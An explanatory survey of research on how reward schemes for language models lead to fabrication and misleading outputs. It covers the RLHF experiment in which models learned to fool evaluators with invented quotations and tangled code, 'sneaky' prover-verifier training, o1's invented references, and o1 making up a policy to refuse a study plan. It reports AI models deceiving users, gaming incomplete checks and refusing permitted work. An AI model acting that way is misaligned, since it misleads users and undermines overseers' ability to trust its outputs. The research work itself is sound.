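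They gave two reasons for supervising the process. The practical reason was that some of the most important questions, such as the long-term effects of a vaccine, have no outcome to train on for years. The safety reason was that they thought no measure of outcomes can fully separate "things seem good" from "things are good", so more capable systems will eventually find ways to make things merely seem good. They expected systems to tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that was the easiest way to a high score, and they thought this could end in an AI takeover.

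Stuhlmüller and Byun thought this danger lay in the future, because AI systems in 2022 were not yet good at gaming their metrics. They argued that training a whole system end to end almost always improves any single metric, and that DeepMind and OpenAI already had better tools for this than for collecting feedback on steps. They called the race between the two approaches "up in the air" but expected strong pressure to optimise for outcomes, which did materialise.

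One reader of the post objected that outcome-based systems may be easier to make safe. If we know which outcome a system was optimised for, we can often predict how it will fail, which is hard with a process that has thousands of parts. The reader concluded that scarce human effort might be better spent on specifying the outcome. Rewards for abstention later succeeded without any supervision of steps, which gives this view some support.

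The post and the DeepMind paper were not independent warnings. Jonathan Uesato, who led the DeepMind study, commented on a draft of the post. Stuhlmüller and Byun said the post contained almost no new ideas, and they gave most of the credit for any new ones to Uesato and Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*.

### OpenAI's test on harder problems

In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using MATH, a harder set of problems. They collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a reward model on them. When they used that model to select one of many solutions to each problem, the selected solution was correct 78% of the time. This was more accurate than selecting with a reward model trained on outcomes, and the gap widened as the number of solutions increased.

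The experiment used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so it does not show how either kind of supervision changes the model that writes them. It scored the chosen solutions by their final answers and did not count false steps.

The claims about safety went further than the experiment. In its announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI said that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while outcome supervision "may reward an unaligned process". It also noted that the safer method had performed better, whereas developers often expect safety to reduce performance. It added that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

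OpenAI's announcement also discusses hallucinations, but it uses the word for logical mistakes in general. It presents outcome supervision and process supervision as two ways of training a model to detect these mistakes, and outcome supervision as the less effective one. It does not describe outcome supervision as a cause of hallucination, so it did not forecast the fabrication later seen in o3.

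Process supervision also brings back a weakness of human approval, because a rater who judges each step still cannot tell whether a script ran.

### Bad reasoning and false statements to users

None of these authors predicted that rewarding correct answers would make models tell their users more falsehoods. Stuhlmüller and Byun worried about AI systems seizing control, while Lightman and colleagues worried about reasoning that people would not endorse or could not follow.

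Uesato and colleagues came closest to anticipating that outcome-based training would worsen fabrication. They described a student who receives a correct answer with a false explanation, a case in which a user is told something false. They also pointed out that people can hardly rely on even a correct answer to a factual question without seeing its sources. But they did not suggest that a model might invent those sources, as o1 later did.

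The DeepMind researchers were most far-sighted about the limits of their own experiment. In mathematics, a false step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly discourages false steps. They expected this protection to be weaker elsewhere, because bad behaviour can sometimes improve the outcome, such as when a system manipulates its users into reporting greater satisfaction. They thus identified a condition under which outcome-based training would do harm, and it applies to automatic checks as well as human ratings. However, their example involves human approval, and they didn't say whether models would fabricate more as training increased.

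In hindsight, the connection between flawed mathematical reasoning and invented evidence seems close. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* makes it explicit, suggesting that the problem of right answers with flawed reasoning could extend to correct scientific conclusions that rest on fabricated evidence. The paper appeared in October 2025, six months after o3.

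### When rewarding answers improves the reasoning

Researchers have since measured how reasoning changes during training that rewards correct answers, and some of the best evidence shows it improving. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, gave a mathematical argument for why it should. Their main assumption is that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning.

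Suppose half of a model's solutions use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and reach it 30% of the time. Of every 100 solutions, 45 are correct and sound and 15 are correct but unsound, so the trace error is 15/60, or 25%. If the model is then trained to imitate the 60 correct solutions, as in expert iteration, without anyone checking their steps, it will use sound reasoning 75% of the time instead of 50%. If the two success rates stay the same, the next 100 solutions will include, on average, 67.5 that are correct and sound and 7.5 that are correct but unsound, so the trace error will fall to 10%.

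The same calculation shows how training could add false steps. If unsound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and sound reasoning only 60%, a trace error that starts at 60% rises to 69% after one round. This could happen when a model has memorised the answers, or can answer from memory and then make up the support, as the medical model that fabricated more citations seems to have done. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that their assumption can fail in this way and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning.

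To test the argument, they trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics questions and used another model to judge its reasoning. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose steadily but slowly, so trace error fell. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions were still flawed. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers also found many flawed solutions, with sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of 117 correct answers to olympiad problems. Those models had been trained on outcomes, but without figures from before that training, we cannot tell whether it helped or hurt.

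The evidence is more divided on faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) inserted cues into questions. When a cue changed the answer of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, the model mentioned the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. In *RFEval* (2026), by contrast, adding correctness-based training after supervised fine-tuning consistently made reasoning less faithful in two families of models. The *RFEval* comparison is better evidence of the effect of training, because R1 and the non-reasoning model differ in more than the reward used to train them, but the two studies also measured different things.

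### Reasoning that the answer does not need

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained small models on each of 40 tasks, from geometry to sudoku, rewarding only the final answer. Before and after training, they measured whether the model used its written reasoning and whether anyone else could use it.

Their first measure, causal importance, tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning short after each token (a word or piece of a word), and measured how likely the model was to give its eventual answer at that point. If the full reasoning has *T* tokens, *p*ₖ is that probability after *k* tokens and *p*ₜ is the probability after all of them, then

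causal importance = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ),

where the sum runs over every cutting point and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. If a model is 90% sure of its answer before it starts to reason and remains so throughout, every term is zero. The score is high if the model becomes sure only near the end.

The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough to lead someone else to an answer. The researchers removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, because reasoning can pass with important steps missing.

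In Yu and colleagues' main model, which had 3 billion parameters, causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests that the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. Yu and colleagues then trained copies of the model to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these copies were on average about five percentage points more accurate than the models that wrote out their reasoning. On the other tasks, the models trained with reasoning were 18 points more accurate.

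Both measures of reasoning improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. They also improved on the hardest MATH problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits Wen and colleagues' argument, since a model that cannot guess or recall the answer to a hard problem has more to gain from working it out.

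The researchers could also prevent the decline. On eight tasks with very low scores, they first had a model imitate 64 examples of clear reasoning from a stronger model, then trained it on answers as before. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward improved the reasoning without a lasting loss of accuracy.

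If the model settles on an answer and then writes a detailed derivation as though that were how it got there, the derivation is a kind of fabrication. But low scores on these measures can also come from reasoning too vague or empty to be false. By the end of its training, one model wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions, when given a number puzzle called futoshiki.

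## The 2024 experiment in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing

By 2024, researchers had warned for years that people would reward convincing falsehoods. A mathematical theory showed how this could happen when a rater sees only part of what a model did, and two studies from 2023 showed what raters tend to miss. In September 2024, the first systematic experiment with real evaluators tested whether RLHF makes a language model's mistakes harder to spot.

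In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to write either assertively or cautiously, then asked paid raters to mark factual errors. The raters found fewer errors than the researchers did in their own careful check, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Other raters, who scored overall quality, penalized refusing a reasonable request far more than making a factual error. Training a model on such scores would therefore give it an incentive to guess rather than abstain.

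*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) studied models that tell users what they want to hear. For each of 266 misconceptions, it compared answers that corrected the user with a persuasive answer that agreed. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. However, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that raters' preference for agreement was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate.

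Sharma and colleagues got their persuasive falsehoods by instructing a model to write them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training would produce them without any such instruction. (This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied correct reasoning in 2025.)

### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task was reading comprehension. The model received a passage and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose an answer and argue for it. The passages came from the QuALITY dataset and averaged about 5,000 tokens. The second task was to write a Python program that solves a problem from the APPS dataset. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run the program on particular inputs and check what it returns.

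Both models had 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 did the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder the programming. Each first learned to imitate good examples and then went through reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues distinguished three rewards:

- The true reward is 1 if the output is correct. For reading, this means choosing the answer that several people with no time limit agreed on. For programming, it means passing every unit test.
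- The human reward is the verdict of an evaluator who has limited time.
- The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human reward, and the only one of the three that the model receives in training.

The researchers tried two training rewards for the reading task. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages. The other came from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest unit tests and 0 to any other.

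The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, and could write and run their own tests on the programs. They earned more for correct judgements. They rated their confidence that each output was correct from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

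### More approval, but no more correct answers

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose in all of them.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluation error, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
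| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluation error is the share of all outputs that people misjudged, by accepting a wrong one or rejecting a right one. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs they accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and 18.3 percentage points in programming.

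If the number of correct programs stayed the same, almost all the new approvals in programming must have gone to wrong programs, because approval rose by 14.3 points and evaluation error by 14.4. Each additional wrong program that evaluators accepted raised both approval and error, while each additional correct one raised approval and lowered error. The same reasoning for the task-specific reading model implies that, per hundred answers, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong ones and 5 fewer right ones. Their overall error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

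The error rate rose for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people cannot explain the result. Evaluators also kept trying. For reading questions, they used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540.

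The experiment therefore shows a model becoming more convincing when it is wrong, but not becoming wrong more often. If half of a model's answers were wrong both before and after training with the general reward model, evaluators would accept about 23 wrong answers out of every 100 answers before training and 35 after. That is about 50% more, but the error rate on a test that compares each answer with a reference would not change. OpenAI's PersonQA figures for o3 come from that kind of test, so the rise they show is not the effect that Wen and colleagues measured.

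### Invented evidence and unreadable programs

The evaluators also wrote down the reasons for their judgements, which helped Wen and colleagues see how the models had misled the evaluators. One tactic in the reading task was to fabricate evidence. When asked how redirecting funds to open-access journals would affect publishers, the trained model chose the wrong answer, that they would make more money. It supported this with what looked like quotations full of statistics, including a gain of $25.8 million a year to Australia's economy. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. Before training, the model had defended the same wrong answer with general reasoning and no figures.

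Before RLHF, the model invented evidence too, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. The model also contradicted itself, in one case arguing in detail for answer A and then for answer B. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and their logical errors subtler. It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so an evaluator who looked up the quotation would find it there.

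Invented quotations are clearly fabrication, and Wen and colleagues reported them seven months before o3 appeared. But they did not count how often either version of the model invented evidence, so we can't tell whether training made it do so more often or only more skilfully.

The programs misled people in a different way. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, with fewer helper functions, which made mistakes harder to find by reading. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%. The evaluator accepted the worse program but spotted the error in the better one, because it was in a clearly separated function. Tangled code doesn't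 state anything false, so the programming results are evidence about deceptive appearances more generally, not fabrication.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had almost perfectly recognised flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but in this experiment it did little better than guessing.

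### A reward from two unit tests

During training, the programs were scored by running two unit tests, not by humans or a model of human preferences, even though the paper's title refers to RLHF. The researchers chose these tests to imitate people in a hurry, but in the terms now used for reasoning models, this was correctness-based training with an incomplete check.

One of the APPS problems shows how such a check can fail. People in a queue each buy a 25-rouble ticket with a note worth 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The clerk starts with no money, and the program must determine whether everyone can get the right change. Suppose a program looks only at whether the person just ahead of each 50-rouble customer paid with a 25-rouble note. It correctly outputs yes for a queue of 25 and 50, and no for a queue of 50 and 25. If those are the two tests, it earns the full reward. But it wrongly outputs no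 for 25, 25, 50 and 50, where the clerk has enough change for everybody.

A person in a hurry is likely to try the same sort of short queue, which is why training on this reward led the model to mislead people even though no person took part in the scoring. The reward's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation for the full set of tests was only 0.49. A model that learns to satisfy an automatic check may also learn to fool people if the check overlooks the same things they do.

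The programming half of the experiment is more relevant to o3 than the paper's title suggests, because it showed that an automatic reward could make wrong outputs harder for people to detect. The paper appeared in the same month as OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Wen and colleagues warned that RLHF could make future systems better at "pretending to be correct" because the training reward inherits human weaknesses. They did not present their results as a warning about training with automatic rewards.

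### What happened with a complete check

An appendix to the paper describes a version of the experiment that rewarded reading answers only if they were correct and programs only if they passed all of their unit tests. People judged the results for 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under the original rewards.

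This is good evidence that a more complete check helps in programming. Handling difficult inputs did not benefit programs in the earlier runs, but now it did. Evaluators also became more confident in their verdicts, and their confidence was better calibrated.

In the reading task, the reward fully checked the model's choice between two answers but did not depend on its argument. The arguments were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. The model had stopped learning to persuade, but Wen and colleagues did not report whether it fabricated less evidence. Chen and colleagues' medical model fabricated more under an answer-only reward, which suggests that the reading model may not have fabricated less.

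OpenAI researchers had found another side effect of rewarding only correct final answers two months earlier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy rose, but the solutions became very different from those people write, and people with limited time found them harder to judge.

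Their remedy used a smaller model, the verifier, to estimate whether each solution was correct. They sometimes told the main model to be helpful, and rewarded correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. At other times they told it to be sneaky, and rewarded *wrong* solutions that the verifier found convincing. They repeatedly retrained the verifier on both kinds. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The main model had learned to fool people by learning to fool a small model, much as the model in the programming task had by learning to pass two easy tests.

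The helpful solutions were correct less often than those from answer-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call this drop in accuracy a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) proposed avoiding it by training one model to find the answer and a second to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

### What the model and its judge could not see

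Wen and colleagues acknowledged that they studied only two kinds of task, did not compare evaluators of different ability, and asked only whether an output was right or wrong. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll made a more serious criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, a year after ICLR published the original paper. They had planned to build on the experiment but found problems in its code.

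In the reading task, the code cut each passage to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it scored the argument with no way to check whether a quotation was real.

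A model in this position can rarely work out the right answer, so it can raise its reward only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it chose an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

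They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which people find hard to read. They did not repeat the programming experiment, so they can't say how much this mattered.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They said they had intended the reward models to be flawed, because real people with little time cannot check a long article either. They also said they had never instructed the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving, and that many companies with less computing power than the largest labs also shorten texts in training. One reader objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as natural and standard, and that later papers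 had cited it on that understanding.

The reply is a fair defence of the reward model's limited view, because a person reading 250 words a minute gets through about 750 words in three minutes, perhaps a fifth of a typical passage. But it does little to justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer. A developer who wanted correct answers would avoid doing that, and the paper did not mention it. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does.

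The experiment's results are better evidence about when a model fabricates. The model usually lacked the information to answer but had to choose an answer anyway, and the judge that scored it could not recognise an invented quotation, so it learned to support its guesses with convincing fabrications. Supplying the missing information remedied this, even though the reward still came from a model of human preferences.

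The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three set-ups and did not ask people to judge its answers. They showed that the corrected model was right more often, but did not show that its remaining mistakes were easy to spot. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment measured how strongly that incentive affects models in practice.

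### Later evidence that RLHF can make a model wrong more often

In July 2025, three months after o3's release, another experiment measured how often RLHF led a model to make unfounded claims. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping assistants that had product information the customer could not see. The customer wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support in a phone. In a third of the 3,600 cases the cheapest product had the feature, in a third it did not, and in the rest the assistant had no information about whether it did.

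The table shows how a model with 8 billion parameters described the product before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

| What the assistant had been told | Said the product had the feature: before, after | Said it was uncertain: before, after | Said it lacked the feature: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5%, 97.8% | 8.8%, 1.0% | 3.7%, 1.2% |
| Nothing | 20.9%, 84.5% | 62.3%, 9.7% | 16.8%, 5.8% |
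| It lacks the feature | 11.8%, 67.9% | 26.3%, 6.3% | 61.9%, 25.8% |

The share of the assistant's descriptions that did not match its information rose from 29% before training to 56% afterwards. When it had no information, it admitted this in 62.3% of cases before training and 9.7% afterwards. The same loss of abstention later occurred in experiments with correctness-based rewards, but here a reward for pleasing the customer caused it.

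Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's assessment of each product by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave to each option. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between this assessment and what the model told the customer, without making the assessment much less accurate. The study shows that approval-based training can make false claims more common as well as more persuasive.

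### Fewer errors, but harder to spot

Correctness-based training can make the remaining errors harder to detect even when it makes a model more accurate. Pang, Ye and colleagues tested this in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (November 2026), using models that answer questions about images. They built a collection of 2,728 examples and had five volunteers spend up to 20 seconds on each. Some errors were obvious, such as describing a cloudy sky as clear, while others were elusive, such as calling a boat wooden when its material is hard to make out.

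Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a reward for correct answers raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 77.3%. Ten people then judged 100 false sentences from the image descriptions written by each version of the model, mixed together. They recognised 70% of the original model's sentences as false and 60% of the trained model's.

Wrong answers could have become more convincing without the model learning to mislead anyone. Its error rate fell from 46.6% to 19.4% on questions about obvious errors, but only from 67.3% to 43.2% on questions about elusive errors. Training removed more of the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors were harder to notice on average. A similar effect could occur whenever a model improves faster on easy questions than on difficult ones.

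The number of undetected errors may still have gone down. In the question-answering test, the original model made 39.3 errors per hundred answers and the trained model made 22.7. If people detected these errors at the same rates as in the descriptions, they would have missed about 12 of the original model's errors and about 9 of the trained model's. A user would be better off overall but less likely to catch any particular mistake.

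Pang and colleagues then changed the reward so that errors people struggle to detect cost more. A correct answer still earned 1 point. A wrong answer earned

−*m*(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the share of volunteers who had judged that example correctly and *m* is a multiplier that the training program adjusts as it runs. With *m* at 1, a mistake on an example that 80% of people judged correctly costs 0.2 points, and one on an example that only 20% judged correctly costs 0.8. The model trained this way reached 79.0% accuracy, and people recognised 77.2% of its false sentences. On the same assumption as before, only about 5 errors per hundred answers would have escaped notice.

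## OpenAI's o1 system card and the first explanations of its invented references

In September 2024, the same month Wen and colleagues published their experiment, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes their safety tests and reports some cases in which o1-preview invented references even though its chain of thought included a statement that it could not look any up. OpenAI suggested a possible cause, and outside researchers soon suggested others. These explanations came seven months before o3 was released, when nobody yet knew whether the behaviour would become more common.

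### What the monitor found

OpenAI prompted its ordinary chat model, GPT-4o, to check o1-preview's answers and their chains of thought for deception. OpenAI defined deception as knowingly giving the user false information, or leaving out something so important that the user might form a false belief. The monitor flagged 811 (0.79%) of 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts, which stood in for real ChatGPT conversations.

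OpenAI classed 389 of the flagged responses, or 0.38% of all responses, as "intentional hallucinations" because the chain of thought contained some evidence that the answer was false. These came mainly from requests for articles, websites or books, which the model could not check without internet access. Another 183 responses were hallucinations without such evidence, and 18 were overconfident. The remaining 221 had mostly harmless faults, such as an answer that broke off.

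The monitor had correctly classified 92% of a small set of o1-preview's responses, some deceptive and some not, but that figure does not show how many of the 811 flags were correct. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses, it would have flagged more than 8,000, so its false alarm rate must have been much lower. It may still have missed many deceptive responses, since it could detect an intentional hallucination only if the chain of thought contained evidence of it.

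The 0.38% figure also depends on how many of the prompts asked for references, which OpenAI did not report. If 1% of the prompts asked for references and all the intentional hallucinations came from them, the rate for those prompts would be 38%.

### Twelve brownie recipes

In OpenAI's main example, a user had a long conversation with the model about brownies, received a recipe with a few references and asked for more. In its chain of thought, the model planned a clear, well-formatted list with "actual or plausible links", then wrote that it could not retrieve actual web addresses, "so should format plausible ones".

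The answer listed twelve references, and according to OpenAI none of them exist. The first was an "Ultimate Fudgy Brownies Recipe" attributed to Sally's Baking Addiction, a real baking website, with a web address and a summary of the tips supposedly on the page. The answer did not mention that the model had no way to look up links, although this limitation appeared in the chain of thought just before it.

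A milder example involved a puzzle about a word that appears in six texts, including a game's rulebook. In its chain of thought, the model picked "magic" as the most likely answer, raised the option of saying that someone would need to check the texts, and then tried "battle" and "hope" as alternatives. The final answer gave only "magic" and an explanation of where the word appears.

These examples differ from a model getting a birthday wrong because the chain of thought contained the honest answer, or at least some doubt, and the final answer left it out. They are more like o3's story about its laptop.

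### Better test scores and worse reports

OpenAI's standard tests gave little reason to expect more fabrication from reasoning models. On SimpleQA, o1-preview hallucinated on 44% of questions, compared with 61% for GPT-4o. When asked for someone's birthday, o1-preview guessed wrong 32% of the time and GPT-4o 45%. In open-ended writing, such as a short biography, o1-preview made slightly fewer false statements on average than GPT-4o, 0.78 against 0.82.

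The SimpleQA figures also suggest that the reasoning models abstained more. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all the questions, GPT-4o left 1% unanswered and o1-preview left 14%. The difference was larger for the small models, with GPT-4o-mini leaving 1% unanswered and o1-mini 33%. Someone who believed in 2023 that reinforcement learning would teach models to abstain could have taken these results as confirmation.

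However, OpenAI had received anecdotal feedback that o1-preview and o1-mini hallucinated more than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Its red teamers, the outside experts who probe a model for faults before release, noted that o1-preview was more convincing in some domains because its answers were more detailed. OpenAI warned that people might therefore trust its hallucinations more.

The test scores and the reports could both be right. SimpleQA questions have short, single-fact answers and don't require references, so a model could improve on the test while inventing more references. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests did not cover every domain and gave chemistry as an example.

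One result, from the social bias test BBQ, suggested that o1-preview was less likely to abstain than GPT-4o. Some BBQ questions do not give enough information to choose between the people they describe, so the right answer is "unknown". GPT-4o got 97% of these right and o1-preview only 63%. OpenAI discussed the drop as stereotyping and did not connect it with hallucination. The training did not consistently cause such a drop, since o1-mini scored 88%, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 89%.

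### A possible cause and an open question

OpenAI wrote that deception "could plausibly emerge from our models reward hacking during the RLHF alignment step". Training a model to prioritise user satisfaction, for example, might make its answers too agreeable or inaccurate. OpenAI made this general remark before presenting the results and did not test it.

The suggestion repeats the older warning about human approval, and neither explains why a reasoning model would invent more references than a chatbot. RLHF was already standard for chatbots such as GPT-4o, so it only helps explain why a chatbot would invent references at all.

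Some press reports were less cautious. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* first said the behaviour might be linked to reward hacking, then treated reward hacking as what distinguished o1's lies from older chatbots' unintentional errors. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Strawberry “Thought Process” Sometimes Shows It Scheming to Trick Users*, presented the brownie links as an attempt to deceive. OpenAI gave a milder reading, reporting that its monitor had found no case in which o1-preview tried to deceive a user for any reason other than satisfying the request.

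OpenAI ended its discussion by saying it was researching whether "these issues will be exacerbated or alleviated" as it scaled up models like o1. The statement favours neither outcome, so no later result could have contradicted it, and it was not a warning, though it may read like one after o3.

The sentence may not be about fabrication. In the sentence before it, OpenAI wrote that chains of thought might not be fully legible or faithful, and its other stated research aim was to make models easier to monitor, so "these issues" most naturally means illegible or unfaithful reasoning.

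### Lower figures in December

A second card with the same title, dated 5 December 2024, covers the finished version of o1 (OpenAI, 2024). The monitor again checked 102,443 responses but flagged far fewer than before.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged as deceptive | Not measured | 0.79% | 0.17% |
| Intentional hallucinations | Not measured | 0.38% | 0.04% |
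| Hallucination on SimpleQA | 61% | 44% | 44% |
| Hallucination on PersonQA | 30% | 23% | 20% |
| Accuracy when the right answer is "unknown" | 97% | 63% | 96% |

Intentional hallucinations fell from 389 to 43. In 91 of the 180 flagged responses, o1 had invented a policy and then withheld information to comply with it. In one case, a user asked for a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. In its chain of thought, o1 noted that institutions warn against cheating with AI, compared the request to doping and concluded that it should not write the plan. The user received only a refusal. OpenAI did not consider this deception in itself, but it is a fabrication, of a rule rather than a web page.

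Requests for references still produced most of the intentional hallucinations. After a long conversation about detectors, a user asked o1 to cite papers on the problem, and o1 cited a 2018 article about focusing X-rays, with two authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. OpenAI searched for the article and could not find it.

The card did not explain the lower figures. OpenAI had validated the monitor only on o1-preview's responses, so part of the drop may have occurred because the monitor was worse at spotting o1's deceptions. The December card also left out the anecdotal feedback about more frequent hallucination, but it repeated the question about scaling word for word.

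By the end of 2024, the hallucination rate on PersonQA had fallen from 30% to 23% to 20%, and the loss of abstention on BBQ had almost disappeared. These figures would have led a reader to expect the next model to fabricate less. Four months later, o3's hallucination rate on PersonQA was 33%. The measurements varied somewhat, since o1's rate is 16% in OpenAI's April 2025 card, but a four-point difference cannot account for o3's rise.

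OpenAI's published deception rates for o1 and o3 don't show how much deception increased between the models, or whether it increased at all. The later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive, 28 times the rate for o1. But the o3 evaluation used conversations representative of real use, while the o1 evaluation used synthetic prompts, and OpenAI validated the monitors on different sets of examples.

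### A judge that cannot open links

Later in September 2024, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski asked why o1's training would have produced the brownie links. Demski doubted that inventing them counted as satisfying the user's request. When o1-preview was asked whether people who request references want valid web addresses or merely plausible ones, it replied that they generally expect valid ones, so the model could describe what users wanted even though it had invented links.

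Demski credited one explanation to Sahil, who had proposed it when they talked. It depends on several assumptions about training details that OpenAI had not disclosed.

1. OpenAI trained o1 on a large amount of AI-generated text, which included invented links.
2. At least part of the reward came from an AI model that judged how good an answer looked. This judge had no internet access, so it could not open the links.
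3. The judge saw only the answer. If it had seen a chain of thought that planned to make up links, it would have marked the answer down. No other part of the reward punished invented links.
4. Training therefore rewarded plausible answers instead of correct ones, and o1 learned to exploit the difference explicitly in its reasoning.

Suppose, for example, that the judge gives 0.9 to a tidy list of links and 0.3 to an admission that the model cannot look any up. The list gets 0.9 whether or not the pages exist, so training favours it. Now suppose the judge can open the pages and multiplies the 0.9 by the share of links that work. The list then outscores the admission only if more than a third of its links work.

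This account is more specific than OpenAI's. The reward is still based on the judge's approval, and the account attributes the invented references to the judge's inability to check the answer. That inability would matter just as much if the judge were a human rater who never clicked on the links. In Bottman and Oblomkov's later terms, an unchecked claim earned more reward than an honest attempt.

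One reader objected that the first assumption is unnecessary. Web addresses begin predictably and end in hard-to-remember details, so a model trained entirely on real links will still start an address with confidence and guess the rest. Another reader had seen GPT-4 make up research papers too. Demski agreed that earlier models did this, but was surprised that o1's chain of thought seemed to encourage it, because reinforcement learning was supposed to make that reasoning lead to correct answers.

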